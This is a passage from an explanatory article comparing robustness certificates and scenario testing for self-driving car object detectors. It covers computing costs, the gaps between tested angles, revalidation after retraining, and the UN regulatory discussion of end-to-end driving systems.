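Unlike ordinary tests, a certificate also covers the poses between the tested ones. A regulator can check it by parking a car on a test track at an angle the company hasn't been told. A single miss would prove little, because the smoothed detector uses random noise, but repeated misses would show that the certificate does not apply to the real vehicle.

The argument for scenario tests is that they can include real sensors and the whole driving system. A valid certificate for detection would not have prevented the Waymo and Cruise collisions, because the known errors were in prediction. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN rules require virtual, track and real-world testing, which gives a manufacturer several chances to find such errors.

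Computing time is also a reason to test more scenarios. Searching one scene in steps of 0.01° takes two minutes with an ordinary detector, while certifying one takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Engineers could therefore search 6,200 scenes in the time needed to certify 62. If the detector passed them all, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of similar scenes contain a failure at one of the tested angles. These times exclude generating the simulated data, which takes about ten times as long per scene for the search as for the certificate.

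The search could still miss a failure between two tested angles, but a turning car crosses a gap of 0.01° almost instantly, and a parked car is unlikely to sit at exactly the angle where detection fails. For an ordinary taxi service, untested scenes are probably a greater danger than the tiny gaps in a thorough search. Certificates are more useful when the alternative is testing a few widely spaced angles.

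Both kinds of evidence also go out of date when the AI model is retrained. Retraining creates a new version that has to be validated and assessed again, according to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The company would also have to recalculate its certificates each time.

This type of certificate may not suit some newer end-to-end driving systems, which use a single AI model for everything from perception to driving decisions and need not produce a list of boxes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group identify the problems these systems raise before considering changes to the rules. For a system without boxes, a useful guarantee would have to limit the steering and braking commands.
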